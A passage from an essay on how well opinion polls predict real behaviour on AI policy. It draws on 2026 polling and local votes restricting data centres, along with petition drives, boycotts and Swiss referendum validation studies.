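The agreement makes it very unlikely that a single phrase produced the result, but the size of the negative majority is still uncertain. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac reports no middle answer, and the negative share is almost the same in both polls, so many of the people who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited might have given a positive answer if they had been made to choose. The questions also measure different things, since people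 can expect AI to help them personally and still feel uneasy about it.

Agreement also doesn't show how much people care. In another September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. If one voter in twenty chose a candidate based on AI policy and the rest split evenly, a candidate who won 71% of the AI-policy voters would get about 51% of the total vote. That would matter in a close race, but it is a much smaller advantage than the 71% might suggest.

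Many people also know little about AI. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, and that around a fifth say they aren't sure on some questions. The same Quinnipiac survey asked which party would do a better job on seven issues, and 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6% on each of the others. People who haven't thought much about an issue may change their opinions when they hear the arguments.

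Pollsters do sometimes mention a tradeoff. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In an earlier Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. But the downside of slower development doesn't fall on anyone in particular, and the 64% who think AI is moving too fast may not see it as a downside at all. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would still want the standards if their own subscription went up by $10 a month.

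### Voting on data centres

Americans have begun to vote on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes an April 2026 vote in Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, as the first of its kind. According to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. They had also done so in all six earlier contests.

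Ohio held 21 of the November contests, which can be compared fairly directly with a poll taken there three weeks earlier. Ohio Northern University and SurveyUSA questioned 1,650 Ohio adults between 8 and 13 October (Van Wert Independent, *ONU poll addresses data center expansion*, 2026). 57% said they would vote for a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would ban new data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts, 22% said they would vote against it, and 21% were undecided. Among those who had decided, 72% were in favour.

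The amendment wasn't on the ballot, but nine communities voted on local versions of it, and nine more voted on other limits or projects. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that all 18 came out against data centres. Here are some of the results, with one from California reported in CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*:

| Place | Decision | Share for limits |
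|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Restrict future data centres | About two thirds |
| Monterey Park, California | Ban data centres | 86% |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centres | About two thirds |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone land for data centres | About 80% |
| Perry, Ohio | Make developers guarantee promised tax revenue | Over 87% |

The poll would have been a good forecast. If support averages 72% and varies between communities with a standard deviation of ten points, each community has about a 1.4% chance of falling below half, and there is about a 78% chance that all 18 would back limits. If support averaged 60%, the chance that all 18 would back them would be only 4%.

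However, the poll covered adults across Ohio, while the votes took place where a company had proposed a project or residents had organised against one. Places without a dispute rarely hold a vote. MultiState, which tracks state and local legislation, describes a data centre in a Maine town of fewer than 5,000 people, on the site of a paper mill whose closure had eliminated hundreds of jobs. Nobody turned up to speak for or against the data centre, and the local authorities approved it unanimously.

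Results also depended heavily on the exact question. In a poll that Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) reported in July, nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban on construction and 16% opposed one. Yet slightly more said they would support a data centre near their home (38%) than oppose it (34%). Someone using the question about nearby data centres to forecast a vote on a moratorium would have picked the wrong side. People can sincerely support both a nearby data centre and a temporary ban if they want to know what the data centre will cost them before anyone builds it.

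### Opposing a data centre and opposing AI

These votes are weaker evidence about attitudes to AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters talked about energy bills, land use and local control. In the Ohio poll, 79% expected data centres to push up local water and electricity costs. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and doesn't worry about superintelligence can still vote against a data centre because it might raise their electricity bill.

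Opposition to data centres can also grow without much change in general views of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in summer 2026, twelve points more than in March. Their expectations of AI and views on regulating it hardly changed over the same months, so a poll that asked only about AI in general would have missed the increase.

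Wording also affects these results. Annenberg found 49% opposition to a data centre in March, but Quinnipiac found 65% in the same month, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, which probably explains part of the difference. A ballot paper has no such option, so the share opposed among people who take a side is usually the better forecast of a vote. In Annenberg's summer poll, that share was 81%.

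The effect of AI on elections for office is harder to detect. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres a central issue in Ohio's Senate race and won (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats across the country in the same election, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. The effect is clearer in Piqua, where voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a data centre for Meta.

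Politicians may also act before anyone votes. Rogelberg (2026) counted 125 local data center moratoriums in Ohio before the November results. A poll can therefore help predict what a town council will do even if hardly any of the people polled act themselves.

### Signatures, subscriptions and donations

Polls are much worse at predicting actions that take effort. Volunteers needed more than 413,000 valid signatures in about three months to put the Ohio amendment on the 2026 ballot, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). Ohio has roughly nine million adults, so the 57% who said they would vote yes represent about five million people, and signatures from one in twelve of them would have been enough. In June, Henry (2026) reported in *Data center ban won’t be on fall ballot* that the amendment would miss the November ballot and that the organisers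 now hoped for 2027. Volunteers probably never asked most supporters to sign.

In a small town, a few committed people can force a vote on a data center ban. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* describes a petition with 336 valid signatures, about 4% of the city's 8,197 registered voters. Trenton went on to pass the ban. Predicting whether the city would hold a vote required knowing about the organisers, whom a poll of 1,000 Ohioans would almost certainly have missed.

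Joining a boycott requires a greater sacrifice than voting for a limit. Voting takes a little time and, if enough others agree, produces a rule that binds everyone. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription loses the chatbot, while the company keeps nearly all its customers. Widespread concern is therefore a poor basis for forecasting widespread cancellations, though a lack of cancellations is little reason to dismiss the concern.

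Usage figures can also hide a boycott. If a million people cancel in protest and three million others sign up, the total rises by two million. The share of Americans who have never used AI is even less useful, because someone who quit in disgust still counts as having used it. A company could ask subscribers whether they intend to cancel over some decision, then check its billing records a month later.

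Researchers can measure real action within a survey by inviting people to sign an actual petition or give part of their payment to a campaign. This filters out some of the people who agree only because agreeing commits them to nothing. In Lee's experiment with a children's cancer charity, about twice as many people said they would give $5 as actually did, and there is no obvious reason to expect more accurate answers about a campaign to regulate AI. But signing a petition with one click during a survey is much easier than finding one on one's own, so even this method probably overstates how many people would act unprompted.

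### Checking survey experiments against real votes

The best evidence on whether stated policy preferences predict real votes comes from Switzerland. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and sent voters an official description of each applicant beforehand. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used the results to estimate how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected an applicant's support. They then showed hypothetical applicants with the same kinds of characteristics to a representative sample of the same population. The survey estimates closely matched the referendum estimates. In the best design, in which people judged two applicants side by side, they were within two percentage points on average.

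This result concerns the effects of individual details on support. As Fitzgerald's equation shows, a survey can get those effects right even if it gets the overall level of support wrong, so the study doesn't establish that 57% support in a poll means 57% of the vote. The conditions for prediction were also unusually good, because people faced the same decision with the same information in the survey and the referendum, and voting takes little effort. Few questions about AI policy come close to those conditions, but questions about data centres could. Researchers could vary a proposed project's power use, tax breaks and water supply in a survey, then compare the effects on support with the differences in vote share between towns that voted on different projects.

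Votes can also misrepresent what people want. In May 2026, Richland County in Ohio voted to keep a ban on renewable energy projects. About one voter in five may have misunderstood the ballot, according to an early analysis of exit surveys in Canary Media's *Confusing ballot wording may have tipped Ohio vote on renewables ban*. The researcher estimated that 54% would have voted to lift the ban if everyone had voted for what they said they wanted. The true majority is uncertain, because only 1,193 of the 23,042 voters filled in the survey, at a dozen locations, and those who agreed to may have differed from the rest. Still, a poll that differs from a vote isn't always wrong, since some voters may have misunderstood the ballot.

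### A mandate or a forecast

People use polls to find out what citizens want, which a government might treat as a mandate, and to predict what citizens will do. The AP-NORC result is evidence that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, even if they use ChatGPT and never sign a petition. That evidence would be weaker if respondents misunderstood the question or would change their minds after hearing the downsides of a slowdown.

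A poll meant to establish a mandate should reflect all citizens, including those who never vote, but a poll meant to forecast a result needs only those who will vote. Suppose a town has 8,000 voters, of whom 45% want to ban data centres and 55% don't. If 30% of the ban's supporters and 10% of its opponents turn out, the ban wins by 1,080 votes to 440, or 71% to 29%. A poll could correctly find that most of the town's voters oppose the ban and still be badly wrong about the result. Turnout can easily be this low. In Trenton, only 1,277 of the 8,197 registered voters took part in the November 2025 election.

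Polls can show clear public support for a goal without showing which policy people want. When Quinnipiac asked in September what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. In total, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, but a government would have to choose between two quite different policies, neither of which has majority support. It is also unclear whom people want to make that choice. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

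The same distinction could apply to the hospital. If most of its nurses say that a person should check every note the AI tool writes, the hospital has a good reason to consider requiring those checks, even if the same nurses often skip them when busy. To forecast how many notes the nurses will check without a rule, it would have to look at how often they actually check them.
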